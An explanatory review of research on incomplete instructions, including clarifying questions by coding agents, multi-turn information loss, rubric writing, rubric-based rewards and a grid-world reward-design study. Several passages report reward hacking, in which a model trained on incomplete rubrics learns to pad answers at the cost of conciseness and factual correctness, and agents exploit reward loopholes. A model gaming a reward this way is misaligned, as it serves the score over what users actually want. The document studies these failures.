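Only the two Sonnet models distinguished summaries from full issues well under any prompt. Llama asked questions about both at nearly the same rate, and Qwen never asked any, even though it was one of the best open-weight coding models of its time.

The experiment counted only questions asked in an agent's first three turns. The Sonnet models tended to look through the code before asking, so in some of the runs counted as misses, they may have asked a little later.

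In another way, the test was too easy, because a vague two-sentence summary looks nothing like a full report with code and error messages. Even real issues that reviewers had judged too vague usually contained more technical detail than these summaries. Agents would probably do worse at noticing a single missing requirement in an otherwise detailed request, such as a travel prompt that looks finished but leaves out visas.

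Training can improve this judgment. *CLEAT* (2026) presents a method for teaching agents when a question is worth asking. On a different set of instructions, its agent asked a question in response to 85.6% of the vague ones and correctly decided whether to ask in 84% of all cases.

### Newer models on freelance jobs

The models in the GitHub study are now old, but missing information still causes newer ones a lot of trouble. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, built 100 tasks from real jobs on Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, where each client had paid at least $4,000. An agent receives an incomplete request and can question a simulated client for as long as it likes. It then builds the software without further help, and succeeds only if the program passes every test. The researchers ran two of their nine models under all three conditions:

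| Model | No questions | Questions first | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed 62% of the gap for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. The best of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, solved 67% of the tasks after asking questions. The researchers did not test it with the complete requirements, so nobody knows how many of its 33 failures came from missing information.

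The very low success rates when agents ask no questions exaggerate how badly an agent would serve a real client. The missing details include how to start the program and what format its output should have. An agent can't guess these, and an automatic test fails the program if they're wrong, but a person trying it out could adapt to a different command or file format.

Agents did not always understand the answers they got. In a separate run after the conversation, each agent answered questions about what the client wanted. Depending on the model, the agent answered incorrectly on 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that were hidden at first and that the client had then fully explained.

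### Details that arrive one message at a time

A user can also look at the first result and add what they forgot, without waiting for the model to ask. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works by splitting 600 complete instructions into small pieces. The tasks included programming, database queries, arithmetic and summarizing documents.

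In one of the arithmetic problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while two melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to get to 60. In the split version, the first message contains only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add the rate, the target and the melting, with at most one new piece of information in each. A model that answers when it has only the rate and the target will get three hours. The correct answer is five hours, because melting reduces Jay's gain to 12 snowballs an hour.

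Across 15 models, performance was 39% lower on average when the instruction was split across several messages. When the researchers listed the same pieces in a single message, the models kept 95% of their original performance. The pieces therefore contained nearly everything the models needed, and most of the loss came from spreading them over several messages. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, splitting an instruction into just two messages was enough to lower performance.

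The models could often still do the tasks, but they became unreliable. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times. Scores in the best runs fell by only 16% on average, while the difference between the best and worst runs more than doubled. Models tended to answer too early, make assumptions about unknown details, and keep their first answer after learning more.

Repeating the information only partly fixed the problem. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9% when it received all the pieces in one message and 59.1% when they arrived separately. It scored 65.3% when every message repeated all the earlier ones, and 76.6% when a final message listed everything again. That final message gave it the same list that had produced 90.9% in a fresh conversation, so its earlier answers probably lowered its score.

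Adding a forgotten requirement partway through a conversation therefore works less well than stating it at the start. Laban and colleagues recommend asking the model to gather everything the user has said so far, then pasting the result into a new conversation. Their findings also suggest that it is better for the model to ask questions before the first draft, although they did not test this directly.

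The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and no one had told them that more information was coming. The loss also depends on the task. When two models translated a ten-sentence document two sentences at a time, they did about as well as when they received it all at once. Late details hurt performance most when they change the whole solution, as the detail about melting snowballs does.

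### Choosing which question to ask

An agent that can ask only a few questions needs a way to compare them. A common measure is expected information gain, which *CLARINET* (2024) uses for search and *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) uses for problem solving. It starts from a list of things the user might mean and a probability p for each. The agent's uncertainty, or entropy, is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

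The expected information gain of a question is the uncertainty before asking, minus the average uncertainty that will remain after the answer:

gain = H(before) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer)

Suppose someone tells an agent to "remove the duplicate customers" from a database. The agent considers four intentions equally likely: delete the older copy, delete the newer copy, merge the two, or only mark them for a person to check. H is therefore 2 bits.

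The agent could ask, "Should I keep the information from both copies?" A yes leaves merging and marking, and a no leaves the two kinds of deletion. With two possibilities left, the remaining uncertainty is 1 bit, so the gain is 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

It could instead ask, "Should I change the records or only mark them?" There is a one in four chance that the answer is "only mark them", which leaves only one possibility. Otherwise, three possibilities remain, with an entropy of log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. The expected gain is 2 − 0.75 × 1.58 ≈ 0.81 bits.

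By this measure the question about keeping information is better, and one more question would always settle the rest. But the measure doesn't account for how much each mistake matters. Suppose that changing records the user only wanted marked takes ten minutes to repair, and so does only marking records the user wanted changed. Choosing the wrong kind of change takes one minute to repair. An agent that asks nothing does best to pick one of the changes, with an expected repair time of 3 minutes. Asking about keeping information reduces this only to 2.75 minutes, because the agent may still confuse merging with marking. Asking whether to change the records at all reduces it to 0.5 minutes. If answering takes the user a minute, only the question about whether to change the records is worth asking, even though its information gain is lower.

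*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) takes this approach, comparing the value of asking with the value of acting immediately. It shows that expected information gain is the special case in which asking carries no penalty and the only goal is to reduce uncertainty.

Both calculations need a list of possible intentions, which the agent has to come up with itself. If the user wanted the duplicates moved to an archive, the agent wouldn't learn this from either question unless the user volunteered it. The agent can look for possibilities by writing several programs for the same request and comparing what they do. This fails when every program rests on the same assumption, as often happened in the ten-program experiment described earlier.

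Comparing programs can also produce too many questions. According to *CONTRA* (2026), ClarifyGPT, an earlier system that compares programs, asks many unnecessary ones. *CONTRA* describes a method that keeps only questions whose answers would change what the program does. In tests with four models, this method balanced asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones better than the methods it was compared with. With the same underlying model, it also found more of the necessary questions than the coding tools Claude Code and OpenHands.

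### Asking people about their own preferences

In the coding studies above, a language model played the user. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment with 388 people. The tasks were about things people disagree on: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept as valid.

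GPT-4 questioned some of the participants for five minutes in one of three ways:

- It made up concrete cases for them to judge, such as an article or an email address.
- It asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether they enjoy reading about health.
- It asked open-ended questions, such as what they do in their free time and why.

Others wrote a short paragraph describing their preferences. Everyone then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their answers from what they had told it or written.

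The questions led to better predictions than the written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when the score also included speed. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraphs in all three domains, although the difference for stealing bread was not statistically significant. Participants generally found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing a prompt, and often less so.

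The email task shows why concrete cases can help. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk", but later accepted one ending in .edu. The participant probably had no firm rule about endings before seeing that example. In this task, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information about the person, though the difference may be due to chance.

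Questions might also change what people want. Li, Tamkin and colleagues compared the final judgments of people who had answered questions with those of people who had written paragraphs, and saw no sign of this. Rahman and colleagues found a temporary shift in reported values, but their participants discussed a dilemma with the model instead of answering short questions about their preferences.

### Users who don't know the answer

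A simulated user is given the complete requirements, whereas a person who left something out may never have thought about it. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks and found that the simulated users gave more information at the start and complained less often when something went wrong.

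In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Tests with simulated users overestimated how well agents did on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. Replacing the model that played the user changed success rates by up to nine percentage points.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues admit that their simulated user may be too cooperative, but nearly everything it could reveal came from what real people had written about the issue, so those people knew it. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence about details that people know but leave out, and much weaker evidence about requirements they have not yet worked out.

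Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, made their simulated users less ideal by modelling them on real conversations between developers and coding agents. Some knew exactly what they wanted, some were vague, and some changed their minds. Across 341 tasks that involved building games, small applications and websites, asking questions improved both the written requirements and the resulting software. But agents had long conversations with the vague users and learned little from them. Users who changed their minds often revealed new requirements late, so a short round of questions at the start would miss them.

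When users are vague, it may help to ask them about examples. A person who can't say what makes an email address valid can still accept or reject a particular address, just as the students Bond and colleagues studied recognized objectives they had failed to list. None of the simulations can show whether a question reminds someone of a forgotten requirement, because the simulated users have the full list.

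### Questions that waste the user's time

Asking more questions does not necessarily produce better results. In the GitHub study, Qwen 3 Coder asked 6.0 questions per issue on average and Claude Sonnet 4 asked 4.0, yet the answers they received contained about the same amount of new information. Sonnet looked through the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. Qwen sometimes asked where a file was, was told, and then searched for it anyway.

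Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, trained a small model called CLARITI to ask fewer and better questions. Training rewarded it for questions that the issue did not already answer, that were specific to that issue, that the user could answer, and that concerned information likely to affect success. They tested it on 250 shortened GitHub issues, with the same coding agent doing the repairs each time:

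| Who asked the questions | Questions per issue | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, with the full issue | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI solved only three more issues than GPT-5, so they did about equally well, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. When the researchers removed the part of the reward that depended on whether the user could answer, the agent solved only 24.4% of the issues, hardly more than with no questions. Even with the complete reward, only 37% of CLARITI's questions asked for something that was in the full issue but missing from the shortened one.

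Models also tend to ask standard questions that would fit almost any bug report. About 30% of GPT-5's questions were about how to reproduce the problem and only 10% were about the error itself, such as the exact message, though information about the error had the strongest association with success. For CLARITI, 26% of questions were about the error. Removing the reward for important information lowered CLARITI's success rate to 32.0%.

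The ranking of what matters is uncertain because the estimates for different kinds of information overlap. The paper is also inconsistent about which kind people leave out most often. Its table lists error information as missing from 65% of vague issues and expected behaviour from 33%, while the text reverses these figures. The paper's claim that people mostly omit less important details depends on which version is right.

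An agent that asks all its questions at the beginning interrupts the user only once. In the Upwork conversations behind *SWE-Clar*, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the client's first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. A round of early questions could therefore catch many of the missing requirements, although the client would still need a way to add the rest. The coding studies count questions but do not measure how annoying people find them.

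### How often coding tools ask

Agents in everyday use do ask questions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study of how people use its models. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most demanding tasks as on easier ones.

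Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions for *SWE-chat* from open-source developers who had agreed to share them, most of whom used Claude Code. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, and the agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification.

Putting a model inside a coding tool doesn't necessarily help it make better use of the answers to its questions. Chen and colleagues compared models working alone with the same models inside coding tools that let them read files and run commands. The models asked questions more effectively inside the tools, but the requirements they wrote afterwards were no better.

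Developers in the *SWE-chat* sessions did much of the clarifying themselves. In 45.7% of turns, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something had failed. Many of these complaints probably concerned plain mistakes, so the figure doesn't measure how often developers had left something out. But when a correction does supply a missing requirement, it arrives after the agent has committed to an answer, and Laban and colleagues found that models have trouble using such information at that point.

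## People writing criteria to grade a model's answers

A developer who corrects a coding agent judges one piece of work at a time. To judge thousands of answers, people write a rubric, a list of criteria for a person or another language model to grade by. Writing a rubric is much like writing a prompt, because the writer has to say in ordinary language what a good answer needs. Developers also train models to score well on rubrics, and a rubric used this way works as a reward function.

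The validators Yang and colleagues used for product prompts checked answers against requirements the researchers had set beforehand. Most people writing a rubric have no such list, and some discover what it should include only by grading answers.

### Criteria that changed during grading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, present EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a model's answers:

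1. GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt and suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to.
2. For each criterion, GPT-4 writes several possible checks. Some are short programs and others are instructions for a model that acts as the grader.
3. While this runs, the developer marks answers as good or bad.
4. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that agrees best with the developer's marks.

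The researchers watched nine practitioners, all with experience building language-model products, use EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. The answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had processed 100 tweets. It was prompted to pick out up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, describe each in a sentence, and not extract hashtags as entities.

Participants needed criteria to grade the answers, but grading also changed their criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad answer, and the same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria.

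Two of them, for example, had a criterion that the entities should be proper nouns. At first they marked an answer as bad if it contained even one entity that wasn't. After reading more answers, both decided that only most of the entities had to be proper nouns. An answer listing "Nike", "Serena Williams" and "shoes" would fail the first version and pass the second.

The two participants formed their later standard in response to the answers, so no questionnaire beforehand could have revealed it. They had not forgotten the criterion, which was already on their list, and if asked at that point whether every entity must be a proper noun, they would presumably have said yes.

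Other changes are harder to classify. Someone who adds a criterion after seeing a new kind of mistake may not have thought of it before. The rule about hashtags is an in-between case. When a tweet contained #Nike, one participant didn't want Nike in the answer, while another wanted it there without the symbol. A careful interviewer could have asked about this in advance, but only if they had thought of such a tweet. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

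Eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised by how well GPT-4's suggestions reflected the criteria they wanted. The suggestions worked much like a master list, but they did not prevent the drift. Participants' ratings of whether the final checks matched their grades ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale. Shankar and colleagues attributed the low ratings mainly to participants' uncertainty about their own criteria.

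The paper concludes that nobody can fully determine criteria before judging outputs, and suggests that criteria may never settle, however long people grade. Nine people in 40-minute sessions are weak evidence for such broad claims. The researchers also supplied the task, because the participants' own data might have been confidential, and people probably have less settled views about somebody else's tweets than about their own product. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), teaching experts wrote criteria for a chatbot over several sessions and made no major structural changes to them after trying it. Criteria drift does happen, then, but not always, and experience with the subject may reduce it.

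### What experts, lay users and models left out

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, compared what experts, lay users and language models leave out of their criteria. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users who had been clients of a dietitian or had worked with a tutor. Each person wrote criteria for three requests in their field, such as advice on losing weight, then read three models' answers to each request and added or revised criteria. Five language models did the same.

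The table shows the average number of each of four kinds of criteria in the nutrition tasks. The "after" figures count only criteria that participants added or revised after reading the answers, so a lower figure doesn't mean they dropped earlier criteria.

| Kind of criterion | Dietitians, before | Dietitians, after | Clients, before | Clients, after | Models, before | Models, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
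| Easy to understand | 0 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Visual formatting | 0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Safety of the diet | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Asks the user follow-up questions | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The dietitians began with professional standards, such as limits on added sugar. They wrote criteria about whether a client could follow the advice only after seeing answers that were hard to read. The clients thought of layout from the start but never wrote a criterion about whether a diet was safe. Similarly, in mathematics, the teachers mentioned formatting only after reading answers, and the lay users never wrote criteria about whether the concepts or terminology were correct.

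Most of these look like ordinary omissions. A dietitian would surely have agreed beforehand that advice should be easy to understand, so a checklist could have prevented this one. But dietitians writing the checklist alone might have left it out, which is a good reason to ask both groups.

The models' criteria mostly restated the request. After reading the answers, the models described what was there but did not add criteria about what was missing or wrong. For example, one answer on losing weight recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling. A dietitian added a criterion ruling out both, but the models did not flag the problem. These were 2024 models working from a deliberately minimal prompt, so current ones might do better.

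### From rubric to reward

In training, a judge model decides which criteria an answer meets, and a formula turns its decisions into a reward. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use a weighted average:

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ ÷ Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. The weight is 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a particular pitfall.

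*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of someone asking how to test for carbon dioxide. Suppose the rubric for this question has three weighted criteria: the answer names the limewater test (1.0), explains why limewater turns milky (0.7) and gives the chemical equation (0.3). A short, correct answer without the equation earns 1.7 ÷ 2.0 = 0.85. Another answer meets all three criteria and earns 1.0, even though it also claims that no other gas turns limewater milky, which is false because sulphur dioxide does too.

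Training usually generates several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so here it would favour the answer with the mistake. Adding the criterion "makes no false claims" with a weight of 0.9 reverses the ranking. The short answer now scores 2.6 ÷ 2.9 = 0.90, and the one with the mistake scores 2.0 ÷ 2.9 = 0.69.

Rezaei and colleagues prove a limit on how far missing criteria can lead training astray. If g is the change that training makes to the model at one step and g* is the change it would make with the complete rubric, then

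‖g* − g‖ ≤ K × (total weight of the missing criteria)

where K depends on the model being trained. This is only an upper limit. A missing criterion that every answer meets anyway does no harm, however large its weight.

Even a stated criterion may have no effect. If all the answers in a group meet it, or none do, it can't favour one answer over another. *RuACT* (2026) reports this for 61% of the question-criterion pairs it examined. A criterion also has little effect if the judge too readily decides that answers meet it. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes how training can then reinforce generic statements instead of the specific information the criterion requires.

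Gunjal and colleagues had models write most of their rubrics. A small model scored 32.0% on 1,000 medical questions after training on rubrics that another model wrote from the questions alone, and 35.9% when the rubric writer also had a reference answer. Training on human-written rubrics produced 34.8%, and training on a judge's overall rating without a rubric produced 23.9%. A good answer apparently helps a model identify what a rubric should contain.

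In these comparisons, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score. This did better overall than adding up the weights, perhaps because a judge giving a single score can also mark an answer down for a fault that isn't in the rubric.

### Rewarding what an answer includes

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how training on an incomplete rubric affects a model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on medical questions with automatically generated rubrics and a fairly reliable judge. Three stronger models then compared its answers from before and after training. These models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they were given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they were not.

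After training, the model's answers were rated on seven-point scales without the rubric. They scored higher on completeness (+1.07) but lower on conciseness (−2.91), relevance (−1.10) and factual correctness (−0.85).

The rubrics suggest why. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, made up 90.2% of the total weight, while criteria about being correct or leaving something out made up only 8.6%. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing all the ways it might mislead or ramble. Physicians writing rubrics for HealthBench, a medical benchmark, put less of the weight, 76.1%, on things to include.

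This explanation is plausible but unproven, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the model with more criteria about what to avoid. The judges that worked without a rubric were also language models and may all favor short answers. Still, the three judges came from different companies and agreed on the direction of each change.

Checking the criteria in a rubric won't necessarily reveal that an important one is missing. For *PRBench* (2025), finance and legal experts wrote rubrics, and reviewing experts agreed with them 93.9% of the time on whether the rubrics were valid, but a rubric made up entirely of valid criteria can still be incomplete. Making the stated criteria stricter doesn't help either. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the whole reward to zero when an answer fails an essential criterion, so that a model can't make up for the failure elsewhere,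 but somebody still has to list that criterion.

### Adding criteria during training

Rezaei and colleagues tried to fill gaps in the rubrics during training. They started with human-written rubrics, which had about 10 criteria per question for general requests and 18 for science problems. At each step, o3-mini compared eight pairs of answers, each with one from the current model and one from an earlier version, and wrote new criteria for differences the rubric didn't cover.

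The table shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers to a standard set on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions. The last column corrects for judges' tendency to prefer longer answers. The two bottom rows use different earlier versions for the comparison.

| Training | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
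| Human-written rubrics plus a fixed set of general criteria | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| Criteria added, compared with the original model | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| Criteria added, compared with the previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% |

The human-written rubrics raised the win rate by 16 points, but none of that gain remained after the correction for length. This fits Mahmoud and colleagues' finding that rubrics mostly reward answers for including more. Adding criteria during training helped by only two to four points after the correction. A fixed set of general criteria helped nearly as much. On graduate-level science questions, added criteria raised accuracy from 36.2% to at most 38.1%.

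Two later papers also found improvements. In *EvoRubric* (2026), a model scored 41.83 on medical questions when trained on fixed expert rubrics, and 44.64 when training added criteria drawn from its answers. *RARE* (2026) made a cleaner comparison by training two copies of the same partly trained model for 20 more steps, one with the original rubric and one with a revised rubric. The copy trained with the revised rubric scored higher in all three styles of video tested.

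People's reactions to drafts can also supply criteria. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) used experts' comments on texts to refine a rubric. The refined rubrics covered more of the content of reference rubrics but sometimes added unnecessary criteria. In four of six fields, they agreed better overall with the reference rubrics.

Generating more criteria doesn't always fix an incomplete rubric. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) found that when a model wrote rubrics from source documents, many of the criteria missing from the final list had been among its candidates but were dropped in the ranking step. A person using a model to draft a rubric may therefore do better to ask for the full list of candidates and make the selection themselves.

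### Criteria bent towards the outputs

When people revise criteria after seeing outputs, they risk coming to want whatever the model produces. This may have happened with the proper-noun criterion, where two participants relaxed a standard that GPT-3.5 Turbo often missed and a better model might have met. They may instead have realized that their first version was needlessly strict, and we can't tell from the study which explanation is right.

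Szymanski and colleagues raise the same concern. After reading the answers, experts, lay users and models all wrote criteria about features the answers already had. One answer opened by telling the user that a cereal was a poor choice, and a dietitian then added a criterion that answers should say this right away. She may have found a good criterion she hadn't thought of, or she may have just liked the example in front of her.

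But the dietitian who ruled out the paleo diet was reacting against an answer. Someone who adds a criterion that the current answers fail is unlikely to be adjusting their standards to suit those answers, whereas a relaxed criterion that lets them pass deserves more suspicion. Researchers could test a relaxed criterion by showing the person who relaxed it an answer from another model that meets the original standard, then asking whether they would still accept a lower one. None of these studies did this.

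Automatic revision can restrict the criteria even more. Rezaei and colleagues told o3-mini to base every new criterion on one of the two answers it was comparing, so if a travel adviser never mentions visas, this method can't produce a criterion about them. It can also turn a mistake into a criterion. The paper lists the sentence "This reaction is specific to CO2" as a desirable feature that the limewater rubric fails to reward, but this is the same false claim about other gases as in the worked example above.

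Even so, the added criteria probably did more than reward the model's existing habits. Rezaei and colleagues also scored the model on new questions with human-written rubrics that nobody had revised, and its score rose slightly, from 61.0 to 63.2 on general requests and from 39.2 to 41.5 on science problems.

*Rubricon* (2026) looks for gaps more directly. A model writes an answer designed to satisfy the current rubric, and a reviewer lists what that answer still lacks. Another model turns those points into criteria, with instructions to reject any that would matter only for answers taking the same approach. This could catch the missing visas, provided the reviewer knows that travellers need them.

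Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write their criteria before seeing any answers, then go back and check them for errors and gaps. They haven't tested this procedure, but it takes little effort, and keeping the first version lets writers see which standards they have since lowered.

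## Practitioners designing a reward for a small grid world

People who write a rubric can rarely work out in advance what behaviour its weights will encourage. In a very small artificial world, a computer can calculate the best policy for any reward function, so researchers can check whether the numbers people write lead to the behaviour those people want. Booth and colleagues did this in the grid world mentioned earlier.

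They also surveyed 24 practitioners who had recently designed a reward function. Of these, 92% had used trial and error: they wrote a reward function, trained an agent on it, looked at the result, and changed the rewards if they disliked it. Most judged the rewards by watching the trained agent or plotting its performance. Seven had caught an agent exploiting a loophole.

### Four numbers for one goal

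In the task, called Hungry Thirsty, an agent spends 200 steps on a grid of four by four squares with a few walls. Food is in one randomly selected corner and water in another. At each step the agent moves one square, eats or drinks, under these rules:

- The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten.
- It can eat only at the food, and only when it isn't thirsty.
- At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. It then stays thirsty until it drinks at the water.

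The task metric is the number of steps without hunger. To do well, the agent has to drink, walk to the food, eat until it becomes thirsty, and walk back.

A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each state the agent can be in:

[hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, neither]

At each step, the agent receives the reward assigned to its current state. The obvious choice is [0, 0, 1, 1], which gives the agent one point for every step it is not hungry. Without discounting, the return then equals the task metric.

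Booth and colleagues gave 30 people an hour to choose the four numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings. All had studied reinforcement learning or used it in research, and 17 were PhD students. The researchers told them the goal was for the agent to eat as much as possible. While an agent trained, participants could see graphs of the task metric and of the return from their own rewards. The first 12 participants worked on a six-by-six grid, which the researchers then shrank because people were struggling.

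The researchers calculated an approximately optimal policy for each submitted set of rewards, and counted the rewards as valid if this policy avoided hunger for as many steps as the best policy under [0, 0, 1, 1]. With food and water in neighbouring corners, 83% of participants wrote valid rewards. In the harder layouts, with food and water in opposite corners, only 47% did, so more than half of these trained people failed to express a one-sentence goal in four numbers.

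The participants could have used the metric as their reward, since every available algorithm could learn from it. But 97% used reward shaping, which means adding rewards for intermediate steps, such as quenching thirst, to make learning faster. Booth and colleagues point out that this was unnecessary. Participants did have a reason to want fast learning, because the researchers offered a $10 bonus for the ten agents with the best cumulative performance. The bonus may explain why people shaped their rewards, but it doesn't explain why so many of them changed which policy was best.

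### Judging one state at a time

The participants thought aloud as they worked, and 83% of them chose reward values by ranking how good it is to be in each state. One participant, P25, gave 1.0 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, because that is the best state, and −1.0 to being both, because that is the worst. P25 considered thirst worse than hunger, and so gave 0.3 to being only hungry and −0.35 to being only thirsty.

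P25's numbers are sensible as a ranking of states, because an agent that is only hungry can eat as soon as it reaches the food, whereas a thirsty one has to find water first. But the agent maximizes the sum of its rewards, and Booth and colleagues found that the best policy under those numbers is to stay at the water and keep drinking.

A rough calculation, which is not in their paper, shows why. It ignores discounting and the 200-step limit. An agent that stays at the water goes about ten steps without thirst, then spends one step thirsty before it drinks again. Its average reward per step is

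(10 × 0.3 − 1) ÷ 11 ≈ 0.18

Now suppose the food is nine steps away, the longest distance on the small grid. If the agent reaches it without becoming thirsty, the round trip looks like this on average:

| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walking to the food, only hungry | 9 | 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 |
| Eating, neither hungry nor thirsty | 9 | 9 × 1.0 = 9.0 |
| Becoming thirsty just after a meal | 1 | −0.35 |
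| Walking back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | 9 × −1.0 = −9.0 |
| Drinking | 1 | 0.3 |
| Total | 29 | 2.65 |

This is about 0.09 per step, half of what the agent gets by staying where it is. The chance of walking nine steps without becoming thirsty is 0.9⁹, or 39%. On the other 61% of trips, the agent has to turn back without eating and loses a point at every step until it drinks. Counting both kinds of trip, an agent that keeps trying to eat averages about −0.08 per step, so the best policy is never to leave the water.

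When the food is only three steps away, trips to it earn about 0.32 per step, more than staying at the water, because the agent arrives without thirst 73% of the time and has a much shorter walk back. P25 could therefore have watched an agent eat regularly in an easy layout and concluded that the rewards were fine. The layout changed at random with each new agent, and food and water were in opposite corners a third of the time. Participants had to train at least three agents, and one who trained only three had about a 30% chance of never seeing that layout.

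Applying the same calculation to another participant's rewards, and to the task metric, gives these approximate averages per step:

| Rewards | Staying at the water | Trips to food nine steps away | Trips to food three steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| P25: [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0] | 0.18 | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| P23: [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0] | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Task metric: [0, 0, 1, 1] | 0 | 0.23 | 0.53 |

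The row for P23 matches Booth and colleagues' finding that these rewards work when food and water are in neighbouring corners but not when they are in opposite ones. P23 was among the 30% of participants who talked about how rewards add up, and warned against a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, because the agent would "accumulate positive rewards at the water". P23's final rewards still gave 0.5 for that state, so knowing about the problem evidently wasn't enough to avoid it without adding up the rewards.

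The warning also needs a small correction, because a positive reward is not in itself a mistake. Knox explains in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the best policy when all runs have the same length. Subtracting 0.3 from each of P25's numbers gives [−1.3, 0, −0.65, 0.7]. The agent now gets 0 for being only hungry, but its best policy is still to stay at the water. Compared with being only hungry, each step of eating gains 0.7 and each step of walking back thirsty loses 1.3, so nine steps of eating don't make up for nine steps of walking back.

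Participants tried an average of 4.1 reward functions each, and half of them identified a specific error at least once before making a change. One realized that a large penalty for being hungry and thirsty would punish the agent on its way back to the water. Others guessed, including P28, who ranked the states much as P25 did and gave one of them "some arbitrary small value".

### A wrong encoding rather than a forgotten goal

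Participants in this study didn't have to work out what the agent was for, so most of their errors were mistakes in encoding that purpose as a reward, such as rewarding the parcel robot for carrying.

The failures with opposite corners look a little more like omissions, because the participants may not have considered the longer walk. But the task description told them that food and water could be in any two corners, and they presumably wanted the agent to eat in every layout. Their numbers achieved this only in some layouts. A developer who tests a travel adviser only on domestic trips makes a similar mistake, but can fix it by adding a line about international trips. The participants had to find four numbers that worked in every layout, by either calculating the returns or deliberately testing the hardest layout.

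Booth and colleagues gave everyone the goal, so their study can't show how often designers forget something they care about. It isolated a difficulty that remains even when designers forget nothing. A designer of a real system faces both problems and may have trouble telling which one caused a bad result.

### Rewards that suit only one learner

Another weakness of trial and error is that an agent's behaviour depends on how it learns as well as on its rewards. Booth and colleagues call a reward function overfitted when it does well with the algorithm and settings its designer used, but does worse than another reward function across a wider range of algorithms and settings.

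To see how much the settings matter, the researchers trained agents on 5,196 reward functions, after excluding some that obviously favoured staying at the water. The agents used Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the return from each action in each state. The researchers varied the discount factor and the learning rate, which controls how strongly a new experience changes the agent's estimates. For each setting, they ranked the reward functions by how many steps the agents spent without hunger during training.

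How well a reward function ranked under one group of settings said little about how it ranked under another, with correlations between the rankings of only 0.04 to 0.12. With the rewards [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], for example, agents averaged about 47 steps without hunger per run at a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 6 at 0.99.

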